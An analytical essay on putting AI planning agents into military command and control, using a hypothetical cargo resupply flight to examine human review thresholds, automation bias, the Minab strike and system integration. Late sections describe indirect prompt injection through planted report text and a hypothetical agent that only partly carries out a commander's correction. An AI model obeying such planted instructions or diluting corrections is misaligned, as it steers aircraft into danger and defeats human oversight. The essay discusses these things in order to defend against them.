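The brigade could fit its thresholds on one page. The duty officer runs the operations room for the shift. On the fallback route, the aircraft circles at the nearest approved holding point for four minutes and then flies home.

| Situation | Trigger | Who decides | Time to answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Reserved | Commander | Until the last useful launch time | The aircraft stays on the ground |
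| Request for an attack on the site | Reserved | Commander | No limit | No request goes out |
| Change to w, the corridors or this sheet | Reserved | Commander | No limit | The old values stand |
| Detour inside the corridors, at most two per flight | None | Agent; the operator may cancel | None | The detour stands |
| Detour outside the corridors, or a third detour | Envelope | Duty officer | 4 minutes | Fallback route |
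| No route meets the deadline and the fuel reserve | Envelope | Commander | 4 minutes | Fallback route |
| Reports conflict | Data | Intelligence officer | 15 minutes before launch, 4 in flight | The agent plans for the most dangerous reading |
| No sighting of the site in the past two hours | Data | Intelligence officer | 15 minutes before launch | The launch request carries a warning |
| More than a 15% chance of loss on the remaining route | Consequence | Commander, then deputy | 4 minutes | Fallback route |
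| Detour that breaks another unit's booking | Consequence | Duty officer, with that unit | 4 minutes | The booking stands |
| Link lost | None possible | Nobody | None | The aircraft flies its stored route; the duty officer warns the forward unit |

In flight, each referral goes out as both a telephone call and a message. The four minutes come from this flight's timing and would differ for another mission.

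### Trying the sheet on two changes

Ten minutes after launch, another headquarters closes a block of airspace on the far side of the lake. The calculator finds a detour inside the corridors that adds six minutes, so the blood would arrive after 48 minutes. Because the current route now breaks a hard limit, the agent doesn't need a five-minute saving to change it. The agent uploads the detour while the operator watches.

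As the sheet is written, the aircraft returns to a route through closed airspace if the operator cancels the detour. Cancelling should instead load the fallback route whenever the old route is no longer allowed.

The moved air-defence site is a harder test. In the earlier example, the aircraft is at the lake 20 minutes after launch, facing a 20% risk on the last leg or a 1% risk on a 35-minute detour. The new report conflicts with the earlier estimate, so the site may have moved or there may be two sites. Suppose a second site would raise the detour's risk to 6%. The detour would still be the best route, and its risk would be well below the 15% limit. Asking the intelligence officer to resolve the conflict first would take four minutes without changing the route. The row on conflicting reports should therefore apply only when the conflict would change which route the agent may send. The officer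 still decides whether to move the symbol on the shared picture.

The 15% limit needs a similar correction. The aircraft's current route exceeds it, and a strict reading would make the agent wait for the commander before doing anything, including sending the detour that would reduce the danger. The limit should apply to the proposed route instead, and the agent should tell the commander about the change as it happens.

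With these corrections, a detour inside the corridors is sent to the aircraft at once. The duty officer has to approve any detour outside them. The aircraft circles over the lake for up to four minutes while it waits, and if approval came at the last moment, the blood would arrive 59 minutes after launch. But at eight referrals an hour, 63% of cases in the ordinary queue would still be undecided after four minutes. Even if the officer dropped everything else, more than a third of these reviews would take longer than four minutes, assuming they also averaged four minutes. In those cases the aircraft would carry the blood home, although a route with a 1% chance of loss was available.

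The commander could widen the corridors before launch or give the duty officer a shorter check to do. The commander could also treat silence as approval for a narrow class of detours, such as those with less than a 5% chance of loss that stay in open airspace and affect no other unit. The officer would then have a limited time to veto a detour. This contradicts the Modern War Institute commentary's advice to abort, which suits strikes, but aborting this flight could itself lead to deaths. The commander would have made the decision in advance and would remain responsible for it. Silence should never count as approval for a launch or an attack.

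The brigade will want to change the sheet as it gains experience, so it should decide beforehand who may do so. The J7 paper advises staffs to develop critical information requirements during planning and review them as the mission changes. Ceder reports that a governance board at Army Cyber Command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. In a brigade, an operator tired of answering the agent's calls should not be the one to raise the threshold for them.

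## Does human review catch the agent's mistakes?

Human review catches some mistakes, but how many depends a lot on what the reviewer can see without the agent. In experiments, cadets who had looked at the evidence themselves rarely switched from their own answer to a machine's wrong one. The duty officer on the cargo flight is in a weaker position, because the threat estimate, the map and the route comparison all come through the agent.

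### What a reviewer needs

Richard and colleagues draw on decades of research into how people supervise machines. An operator needs a working idea of what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and where it stops being reliable. They also need to understand the situation itself, and to have the authority to step in, enough time, and a manageable number of things to watch.

If the agent asks the duty officer to approve a detour outside the corridors, the officer should know which parts of the job the agent does badly, such as turning a patrol's vague sentence into a position. The officer must also be able to open the original reports or call the intelligence officer, since otherwise they can only compare the agent's conclusion with the agent's own summary. They must be able to refuse without proving the agent wrong, and all of this has to fit into four minutes.

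Agents make these conditions harder to meet. An officer's understanding of an agent can soon go out of date if the agent keeps a memory and changes its plan. The research that Richard and colleagues review also shows that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. People who only monitor a system notice failures later. When they have to take over, the time available often predicts their performance better than their experience does.

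A good record makes the problem worse, because operators watch a reliable system less closely. After 200 faultless flights, the brigade's reviewer may be poorly prepared to catch a bad route on the next one.

### Too much trust and too little

In 2003, during the Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes both accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. People also made mistakes, and established practice favoured the automated settings, so a wrong identification could stand unless somebody stepped in.

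Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency of people to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. Teaching people only to distrust the machine could make such mistakes more likely.

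Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries use advice. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shapes of the wings and tail. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft. Most then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

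People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to rely on AI. But the advice was often right, so these figures measure reliance more than error. Among people who doubted their own skill, those with more AI background also used the advice better, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

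In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the advice was wrong, adjusted for background and practice scores | 18.2% | 8.3% |
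| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for a less tested one. Comparable members of the public made almost no distinction between the two. This result is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

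The gap between the groups may overstate the effect of military training, however. The public scored 52% in practice on a question with two possible answers, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the gap remained, but the cadets may still have learned the aircraft better. The cadets also took the test three years later, when people had more experience of AI.

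The last row of the table is probably misleading. The advice was right in about half the trials, so a rate of 44% would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The number of trials suggests that the count includes cases where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were right from the start had nothing to change, but the table seems to count them as rejecting good advice.

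The test also gave reviewers better conditions than an officer checking an agent would usually have. The rates of following wrong advice come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide and had committed to an answer before hearing any advice. The adviser supplied only a label, whereas an agent supplies a finished plan with reasons, which an officer may see before forming any view. The War College team that asked Donovan for a plan took half an hour to notice that the plan ignored resource limits.

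The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning. On the cargo flight, the agent would cause such an error if it failed to mention a second missile site.

### Review in Gaza and at Minab

The Israeli military has used two AI systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected fighters. Early press reports suggested that officers had only seconds to review a target generated by Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and write that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. Their comment is a footnote based on one newspaper's reporting, so it does not settle how long the reviews took.

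If they are right, the most important human decision came before any name reached a reviewer. Suppose a commander accepts identifications that are 90% likely to be correct. One in ten will be wrong, and a reviewer who applies the rule faithfully will approve many of these wrong identifications, even with plenty of time. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an organisation orders its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from senior decisions, not from the operator's bias.

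On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. According to a Bloomberg investigation cited in the article, Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack. The Pentagon had not published its report as of October, and apparently still had not by early December.

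The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that satellite images had long shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst reportedly noted some of these changes as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

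According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, especially Palantir's Maven, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Officials also blamed gaps in information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

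None of this shows that an AI system chose the school. Central Command's commander said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. All three newspaper accounts draw on Bloomberg's reporting, so they do not corroborate one another. If that reporting is accurate, some of the reviewers assumed the software was checking the age of the intelligence, but the supplier did not consider this part of the software's function. The brigade could make the same mistake with its missile-site reports. Its threshold sheet avoids this by assigning the decision to the intelligence officer when there is no recent sighting.

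### Davidovic's case that review cannot work

Davidovic argues that with agents built on language models, even a careful person at the end of the process comes too late, though a more careful one might seem to be the remedy at Minab. Her argument concerns data fusion and battle management in lethal operations and rests on four features of such agents.

- **Initiative.** The agent decides when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person. Even if engineers write explicit rules for asking, she argues, a language model still has to interpret them.
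- **Interpretation.** The model decides what conflicting reports mean, in a way that people cannot easily inspect. This makes it harder to say who is responsible for a bad outcome.
- **Goal-seeking.** The agent breaks the commander's intent into smaller goals and reorders them as conditions change, so it partly redefines the intent.
- **Memory.** Past observations alter how the agent treats new ones. It may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer, who cannot tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake.

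She argues that together these features move two kinds of authority from people to the machine: the authority to make morally and legally important choices, and the authority and duty to form the beliefs behind those choices.

She then proposes, as a minimum standard, that human judgement must form a key part of the explanation and justification of an outcome. Intelligence analysis and fusion largely explain why a force struck one target and not another. If an agent supplies the initiative and interpretation in those steps, human judgement no longer explains the result, so the standard is not met.

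Davidovic considers the objection that people may already exercise enough judgement when they develop and test the agent. She replies that the agent's changing goals and memory take the outcome too far from what its developers or commanders intended. Another objection is that people can oversee the agent as it works. She answers that nobody could follow so much processing in real time, so the overseer would need another AI tool, which would also have to interpret. She leaves open whether it would be enough for people to supervise such a tool.

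The last objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was seen nearby and owns the kind of gun used in the crime, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but an innocent person is charged because of how the police officer selected the evidence. A military officer who approves a target from evidence that an agent selected is in a similar position.

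### Her argument on the resupply flight

The cargo flight isn't lethal, and Davidovic accepts that some other uses of agents may be compatible with human control. The flight is still a useful test because the agent does the same kind of fusion.

If a missile from the known site shoots down the aircraft on the lake route, the commander's decision to accept a 2% risk is central to the explanation. If the missile comes from a second site, which the agent missed because it had already taken the two reports to describe one launcher, the agent's search explains the loss and the commander's approval explains very little. The same aircraft, agent and approval procedure can therefore pass or fail her test depending on what went wrong. Her argument shows that human judgement can drop out of the explanation, but not that it always does.

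Design also affects how often this happens. Davidovic's claim that a model must interpret the rules for stopping holds for rules written into the agent's instructions, but not for the brigade's upload tool, which uses simple geometry to reject routes outside the corridors. She herself recommends building in elements that no language model interprets. The required minimum search and the fixed fusion program also keep human choices as part of the explanation. The agent still decides how to read free text and where to search beyond the minimum.

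The comparison with the prosecutor also suggests a partial answer. Courts can require the police and prosecution to disclose evidence, and the accused has a lawyer who looks for an alibi, so finding what the police left out doesn't depend on the prosecutor alone. The brigade could similarly assign an officer to search for reports that contradict the agent's picture of the situation.

Commanders have always depended on evidence that other people selected, and the missing note at Minab could have misled a headquarters that used no AI. Davidovic could answer that investigators can question an analyst and hold them responsible. Investigators could see in an agent's log which databases it searched, but the reason the agent gives afterwards may not be the real cause of its choice.

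The brigade can use these safeguards because it has up to an hour before launch. A headquarters striking hundreds of targets a day may not spend that long on each one, and her conclusion is much harder to avoid there.

### What happens to the time agents save

The instructor and student who tested agents at the Army's staff college argued that agents take over routine work and leave people free to think. There is some evidence that the labor savings can be large. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the US 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq.

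A headquarters can use that saving for closer review, or it can cut staff and strike more targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours of work, or seven officers on duty around the clock. Reviewing each for an hour would take 42 officers. Proper review at that scale is possible if the headquarters assigns enough people, although specialists who know the sites might be scarce.

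The automation research suggests that reviewers also need a specific task. Telling an officer to keep an eye on the agent wastes the time it saves, because attention fades during passive monitoring. If the agent saves the brigade an hour of collecting weather and threat reports, an officer could use part of that hour to telephone the forward unit, confirm the real deadline and ask whether anyone has seen a launcher. If the brigade doubles the number of flights instead, most of the benefit to the officers' judgement is lost.

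### Making review harder to do badly

**Independent checks** are the most obvious remedy. After the Minab strike, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a source cited by Bloomberg. Such a tool could help if it uses other databases or new imagery, but it may well repeat the error if it uses only the database that misled the first reviewer.

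The same applies to adding a second person. If two officers each miss 60% of errors independently, together they miss 36%. But if both read an agent's summary that leaves something out, both will probably miss the omission. On the cargo flight, one officer could check the proposed route while the other reads the original reports without seeing the agent's conclusion.

A second agent can check more material, but Davidovic points out that the person overseeing it judges whether the agent works, not whether the target is real, and would need different training.

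Richard and colleagues explain that an ordinary approval record can't measure whether reviewers are paying attention, because approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit. They recommend recording each rejection and its reason. The brigade could also measure attention with seeded errors, which are known mistakes put into training runs, such as a route that cuts a corner of closed airspace or a threat report with the wrong date.

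If an officer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, but that range is still a better basis for the referral rule than a guess. Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Too many planted errors, though, might teach reviewers to reject good advice. The brigade would have to plant errors only in rehearsals, so that no planted route can reach an aircraft.

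**Forced comparison** means the officer commits to an answer before seeing the agent's. The aircraft-recognition experiments worked this way, which may partly explain why cadets resisted wrong advice so well. Before the cargo flight, the intelligence officer could mark the missile site's likely position or positions on a blank map, using only the original reports. If the officer marks two sites and the agent shows one at 12.4 km, the officer has found the most important disagreement. There is rarely time for this in flight. Asking the agent for several routes is a weaker substitute, because they may all be based on the same wrong position for the missile site.

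**Explanations** are the easiest remedy to add but may be the least reliable. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that more transparent systems tend to improve people's awareness and performance, though the effects vary between tasks. They also cite evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, especially when they take effort to follow or only make an answer sound more plausible. A fluent paragraph about why the lake route is safe could lead an officer to over-rely on the agent. "The lake route is better unless the site is within 11 km of the bridge" would be more useful because the officer can check it against the reports.

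### When the agent accepts a correction and carries on

A reviewer who finds a mistake still has to get the agent to correct it. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how an agent might acknowledge a correction but fit it into its existing plan. In a hypothetical scenario from the paper, an enemy feeds false data to a group of surveillance drones. The commander tells the drones to disregard a supposed target, but one of them shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from that target.

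Sahoo proposes dividing the actual change by the change the operator intended. Suppose the intelligence officer tells the cargo flight's agent to discard the drone crew's report because the photograph showed a truck. Without that report, the estimated position should return from 12.4 km to the signals unit's 10 km, a shift of 2.4 km. If it moves only to 11.4 km, the ratio is about 0.4. One possible cause is a note based on the report that is still in the agent's memory. Sahoo would require a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones, but he offers no trial data to support these thresholds.

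If the brigade's fusion program recalculates the track from the remaining observations, the ratio should be exactly 1, and a lower ratio shows the officer that something is wrong. The intended change is harder to quantify for an agent's looser judgements, such as how dangerous a valley is. Sahoo also wants the agent to send regular summaries of its state for the operator to confirm, and to take only reversible actions when a confirmation is missing. The brigade could apply this by disabling the upload tool until the officer confirms the summary, so that the agent could still draft detours but not send them.

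## What makes it hard to connect an agent to existing command-and-control systems?

Suppose the duty officer approves the 35-minute detour that takes the cargo aircraft from the lake around the air-defence site, outside the commander's corridors. The new route must still reach both the aircraft and the airspace controller, who keeps aircraft clear of one another and of friendly guns. The aircraft and the controller may well use different systems. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) describes older systems as fragmented, each focused on a single function such as logistics or airspace management.

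A staff officer copying a route from one system into another may notice that a height looks wrong, but software that transfers the route will detect the mistake only if somebody has written a check for it.

| Handover | What passes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signals unit to agent | A report that the site has moved | The agent misreads the position, or obeys an instruction that an enemy planted in the text |
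| Agent to route calculator | The site's new position | The two programs use different map references |
| Duty officer to upload tool | Approval of one route | The agent recalculates after the approval, and the tool sends a different route |
| Upload tool to aircraft | The route file | The radio link drops, and nobody knows which route the aircraft is flying |
| Brigade to airspace controller | The route, in the controller's format | The message has the wrong aircraft or height, or classification rules stop it |
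| Controller to other units | An updated air picture | An air-defence crew sees an aircraft where it expected none |

The mix-up after approval is the easiest of these problems to prevent. The upload tool can tie the officer's approval to a checksum, a number calculated from the whole route file. If the agent then alters even one waypoint, the checksum changes and the tool refuses to send the file.

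### Fixed fields and free text

Most military systems exchange messages with fixed fields. Link 16 is a jam-resistant radio network that aircraft, ships and air-defence units use to share tracks. Its messages are made of 75-bit words in which each group of bits has a set meaning. Ground forces often use the Variable Message Format (VMF), which also has a fixed catalogue of messages but lets the sender omit fields to save time on slow radios. Cursor on Target is a short text record of an object's identifier, type, position, position error, time and expiry, with room for extra details.

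Fixed fields let the receiving software check and use a message without interpreting sentences, but a sender can express only what the catalogue allows. A Link 16 track message has an identity, chosen from a short list that includes "suspect" and "hostile", and a quality number. It has no field for the possibility that what appears to be one missile site is really two.

An agent can describe that possibility in a sentence, but the receiver has to interpret the sentence. Richard and colleagues point out that engineers normally define the interface between two components when they design the system, whereas one agent writes its message to another while the system runs. The brigade can avoid this problem at the agent's output by having the agent fill in a form. An ordinary program then builds the VMF or Link 16 message and rejects any value outside the permitted range.

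*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) describes a planning system that would read the US Message Text Format, which lays out orders as lines of labelled fields, write NATO's equivalent, and connect to several existing US command systems. The system is a design, and the paper does not show that any of these links works in the field. Even a correctly formatted message can contain errors that a format checker would miss, such as a false position.

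### Names, maps and heights that disagree

The cargo aircraft may have a tail number in the maintenance records, a callsign on the radio, a track number on Link 16 and a long text identifier in Cursor on Target. A program has to keep a table matching these identifiers. If the table is out of date, the controller's system may attach the detour to another aircraft, or show the cargo aircraft twice and hold airspace for a flight that doesn't exist. Duplicate reports can also make a position look more certain than it is, as they did for the missile site.

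Map references cause similar errors. A four-figure military grid reference identifies a one-kilometre square by its south-west corner. If a converter passes that corner to the route calculator as an exact point, it can put a launcher up to 1.4 km from where the patrol saw it. Older maps based on a different model of the Earth can add 100 metres or more of error.

Heights may be the most dangerous case, because the wrong value looks as reasonable as the right one. In much of Germany, height above the ellipsoid is about 45 metres more than height above sea level. If the agent's route file gives 600 metres above sea level and the autopilot reads it as height above the ellipsoid, the aircraft will fly about 45 metres too low. A planned clearance of 60 metres over a ridge would shrink to about 15 metres.

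Every height should therefore include its unit and reference, and software should reject any height without them. The brigade can also borrow the readback from civil aviation, where a pilot repeats an instruction to the controller. The aircraft would send back its stored route, and a program would compare it with the approved one on the same map.

### Translation layers and common tool interfaces

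Connecting systems directly takes more work as their number grows. Forty applications form 780 pairs, and each pair might need its own translator. With a shared data model, an agreed set of definitions for things such as aircraft and routes, each application needs only one translator. However, any information the model can't represent is lost in translation, and a change to the model can affect every application at once.

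The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme (NGC2) uses this approach. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports that the technology company Raft will supply it with registries of data and services, programs that transform data, and software that links separate data stores. Even a single army had trouble settling on one model. Two of its divisions spent a year testing different data layers. A team led by Anduril built one from scratch, while Lockheed Martin led work on the other, which was based on an upgraded older network. The Army now plans to merge them.

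The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. Each system gets a small program called a server, which lists the available actions with plain-language descriptions and the fields each one needs. The model picks an action, and the server carries it out. Connecting three agents to twelve systems would take 36 separate connectors without a common protocol, but only 15 with one.

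MCP does not ensure that connected systems interpret data the same way. For example, a server may offer an action for sending a route that requires a height, without specifying whether the height is measured from sea level or from the ground. The model also reads the server's descriptions of its actions, so anyone who can alter them can influence what the agent does.

In ExecutiveBiz's *Ultra I&C CTO Randy Fields*, the technology chief of a defence supplier calls the Model Context Protocol (MCP) a practical way to add AI to older systems. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency issued guidance on securing MCP in May 2026. Neither source is evidence that an armed force has connected an agent to a fielded command system through MCP.

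### Moving a route between classification levels

Armed forces keep information of different sensitivity on separate networks, such as the US networks for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work. A cross-domain solution sits between two networks and lets through only what its rules permit. It can check a message with fixed fields quickly, but free text may reveal a secret in an ordinary sentence, so a person often has to read it. This review could become a bottleneck if an agent sends hundreds of free-text messages an hour.

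For the cargo flight, the report on the missile site might be Secret while the aircraft's control station runs on a lower network. The route file contains only coordinates, heights and times, but a detour around an apparently empty hill shows where the brigade thinks the missiles are, and perhaps that the signals unit can detect their radar.

A cautious rule would give every output the highest classification of anything the agent used to produce it. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the route from reaching the aircraft, which is on a lower-classification network. Before launch, an officer with the authority to release information could approve sending coordinates, heights and times to that network without the reasons for them. The cross-domain software would block anything else.

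The agent should run as a separate copy on each network, because one copy with a shared memory could repeat a Secret report in an unclassified session. The copy on the Secret network would do the planning and pass only the route to less classified networks. Unclassified material is also restricted. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that staff may not put non-public code, configuration scripts or documentation into AI services that the department has not approved.

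### An agent's identity, permissions and records

If the agent uses the duty officer's login, the upload tool will record the officer as the sender of every route, including those the agent sent. The agent therefore needs its own identity. When it works for a person, it should have only the permissions that both of them hold. Otherwise, a clerk could ask an agent with wide access to summarise a report that the clerk isn't cleared to open.

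Each subagent needs its own identity too, and its permissions can expire when the aircraft lands. Braga and colleagues want every instruction to an agent to come from an authenticated source in the chain of command, and they want agents to verify one another before exchanging information. They cite tests in which attacks such as impersonation succeeded up to 100% of the time against multi-agent systems without safeguards.

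Security also has to suit soldiers in the field. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that an early version of the NGC2 tablet made troops repeatedly type long passwords in moving vehicles while wearing combat gloves. Commanders pushed the suppliers to replace this with a single login. If approving a detour took that much effort, officers might start sharing accounts, and the records would no longer show who approved it.

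The tools should write the audit log, rather than the agent. For the detour, investigators would want to follow one route number from the signals report through the calculation and the officer's approval to the aircraft's readback. Richard and colleagues note that such traces show which sources and tools a run involved, but not which of them caused the result. Tracing a decision to the agent's memory also requires the system to record each item's origin from the moment it stores the item, which they say few systems do.

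### Security approval for software that keeps changing

A system needs a formal security approval, called an authority to operate, before it may run on a military network. An authorising official examines the system and accepts the remaining risk. The approval covers a particular configuration, which suits software that changes once a year. An agent can change when a supplier updates the model, staff rewrite its instructions, a technician adds a tool or the agent stores a new note. The Pentagon aims to field new commercial models within 30 days, which leaves little time for a full review of each one.

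The department has been trying to speed up approvals. In September 2025 it announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which aims to replace periodic checklists with continuous monitoring, according to a notice in DoD CIO's *In the News*. Harper reports that software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test code, and file that record with the other evidence about the software.

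A brigade's security staff could decide how closely to review each change to an agent by the new access it creates. A corrected spelling in the map display needs only an automatic scan. A new model with the same tools needs the scan and repeated tests, since it may use those tools differently. A new connection to the fuel database needs new approval because it gives the agent more authority and an attacker another way in. It can also invalidate earlier test results. Nobody can approve every note the agent writes to its memory, so the staff have to limit the harm a bad note could cause.

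### When retrieved text acts as an instruction

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it retrieves as text, so it may mistake a sentence in a document for an order. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this weakness indirect prompt injection. An enemy might plant text in a public web page, an intercepted message or a poorly protected supply database that planning software may read. On the cargo flight, such text might instruct the software to ignore warnings about the valley.

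Officers know to look for false reports, an old form of deception, but a planted instruction is meant to change what an agent does as well as the information it uses. Format checks do not help much, since a harmful sentence can be valid text. The instruction may also spread, because one agent's output becomes another's input. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two models that each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time when attacked separately. An attacker who combined them got unsafe output 43% of the time. The experiment did not use a command-and-control system, but it shows that testing each model separately can miss a weakness in the combination.

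One defence against instructions hidden in the patrol's report is to have a model with no tools read it and pass only a place, a time, an object and a source to the planning agent. The planning agent never sees the original wording, so a hidden instruction cannot reach it. The officer can still open the report. The agent loses some detail, and a false position will still pass because it fits the required format.

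Another is to close the upload tool whenever outside text is in the agent's working record, until the duty officer has confirmed the route.

A rule check that runs when the agent calls a tool, such as the brigade's corridor check, works regardless of what the model has read. It limits the damage from an attack, but a successful attacker could still steer the aircraft onto the most dangerous route the rules permit. The corridors and the 15% risk ceiling therefore matter for security as well as safety.

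None of these measures is complete. In April 2026, Axios quoted Lieutenant General Eubank of Army Cyber Command as saying the Army was at a "very nascent stage" of working out how to defend the AI it uses (*Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*).

### Weak links and smaller models

Headquarters near the front may not always have a fast connection. If jamming leaves a brigade with a radio that carries 2,400 bits a second, a 600-byte track message takes two seconds to send and a two-megabyte photograph takes almost two hours.

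An agent whose model runs in a distant data centre would be too slow, because it sends its working record at every step. A record of 20,000 tokens is roughly 80,000 characters, which would take about four and a half minutes to send over that radio. Compressing the text to a third of its size would cut this to a minute and a half, but ten steps would still take 15 minutes, far longer than the four minutes the duty officer has.

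Transmitting is also risky. DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026) reports that in Ukraine even the smallest signals can get a unit attacked within minutes. An agent that queries a remote database every few seconds could give away the headquarters' position.

The brigade could instead run a smaller model on its own computers. Braga and colleagues suggest running openly available models on national hardware, which would also keep classified data in the country. In the Brazilian pilot study, a laptop system matched image analysts on a ten-question test, which suggests a local model can handle narrow tasks. But smaller models are generally less capable, and the hardware has to work in field conditions. Army officials said some NGC2 equipment struggled in the heat of the Mojave Desert.

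A sensible arrangement would use the larger model before launch, while the link is good, to work out routes for several possible positions of the missile site. In flight, the local software would mostly choose among those routes. The route calculator needs no language model and can run on a laptop.

A weak link also makes it hard to know whether a message has arrived. Suppose 70% of messages get through in each direction. When the brigade sends a new route, it has a 49% chance of receiving the aircraft's confirmation. After four attempts, the chance of having received one rises to 93%. In about 6% of cases, the aircraft has the new route but its confirmations were lost, and in just under 1% the route never arrived. The brigade can't tell these two cases apart, so the controller should keep both the old and the new route clear until a confirmation arrives. Each file also needs a route number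 so that the aircraft can ignore repeats.

When a lost connection is restored, the brigade and the rear base may both have changed their copies of the operational picture. The software should merge the two versions by when each observation was made, not when it was last edited, and send real contradictions to an officer.

### The US Army's prototype

NGC2 is the best-documented attempt to solve many of these problems together. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes its four layers. The transport layer moves information by radio and satellite, the infrastructure layer provides computers and storage, the data layer gives applications a common source of data, and the application layer contains the software soldiers use. A planning agent would most naturally belong in the application layer and depend on the other three.

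In July 2025, the Army gave a team led by Anduril a $100 million prototype agreement for a battlefield communication system. On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office and the authorising official for the prototype, signed a sharply critical internal memo about its security. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that, according to the memo, any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

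Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the NGC2 prototype as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain lasting access without being detected. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes his view that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which does not answer the criticism of the system as a whole. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the report had helped the Army sort and reduce the risks. All three had a stake in the programme, but their account is plausible, since the memo came only seven weeks after the award.

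The flaws would have mattered even more with an agent on the network. An agent acting for any user could have read everything, and without logs nobody could have traced what it did.

The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a draft defence bill would withhold half of the programme's development funds until Congress had enough proof that the system worked.

By the July 2026 exercise in the Mojave, Army officials told Axios, every application underwent code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the system, and scanning continued while it was in use. During recent tests, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in one application and quarantined it automatically. These measures address the problem of unassessed applications, but they do not show whether each user, or an agent acting for one, can now see only what the user's clearance allows.

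Automatic quarantine also creates a new problem for agents because their behaviour varies by design. If the monitoring tools shut down the planning agent while the cargo aircraft is in the air, the brigade needs another way to contact the aircraft.

The exercise also exposed weak connections. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use their tablets. The Army still declared NGC2 ready to scale. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested it, called it "functional but not optimized".

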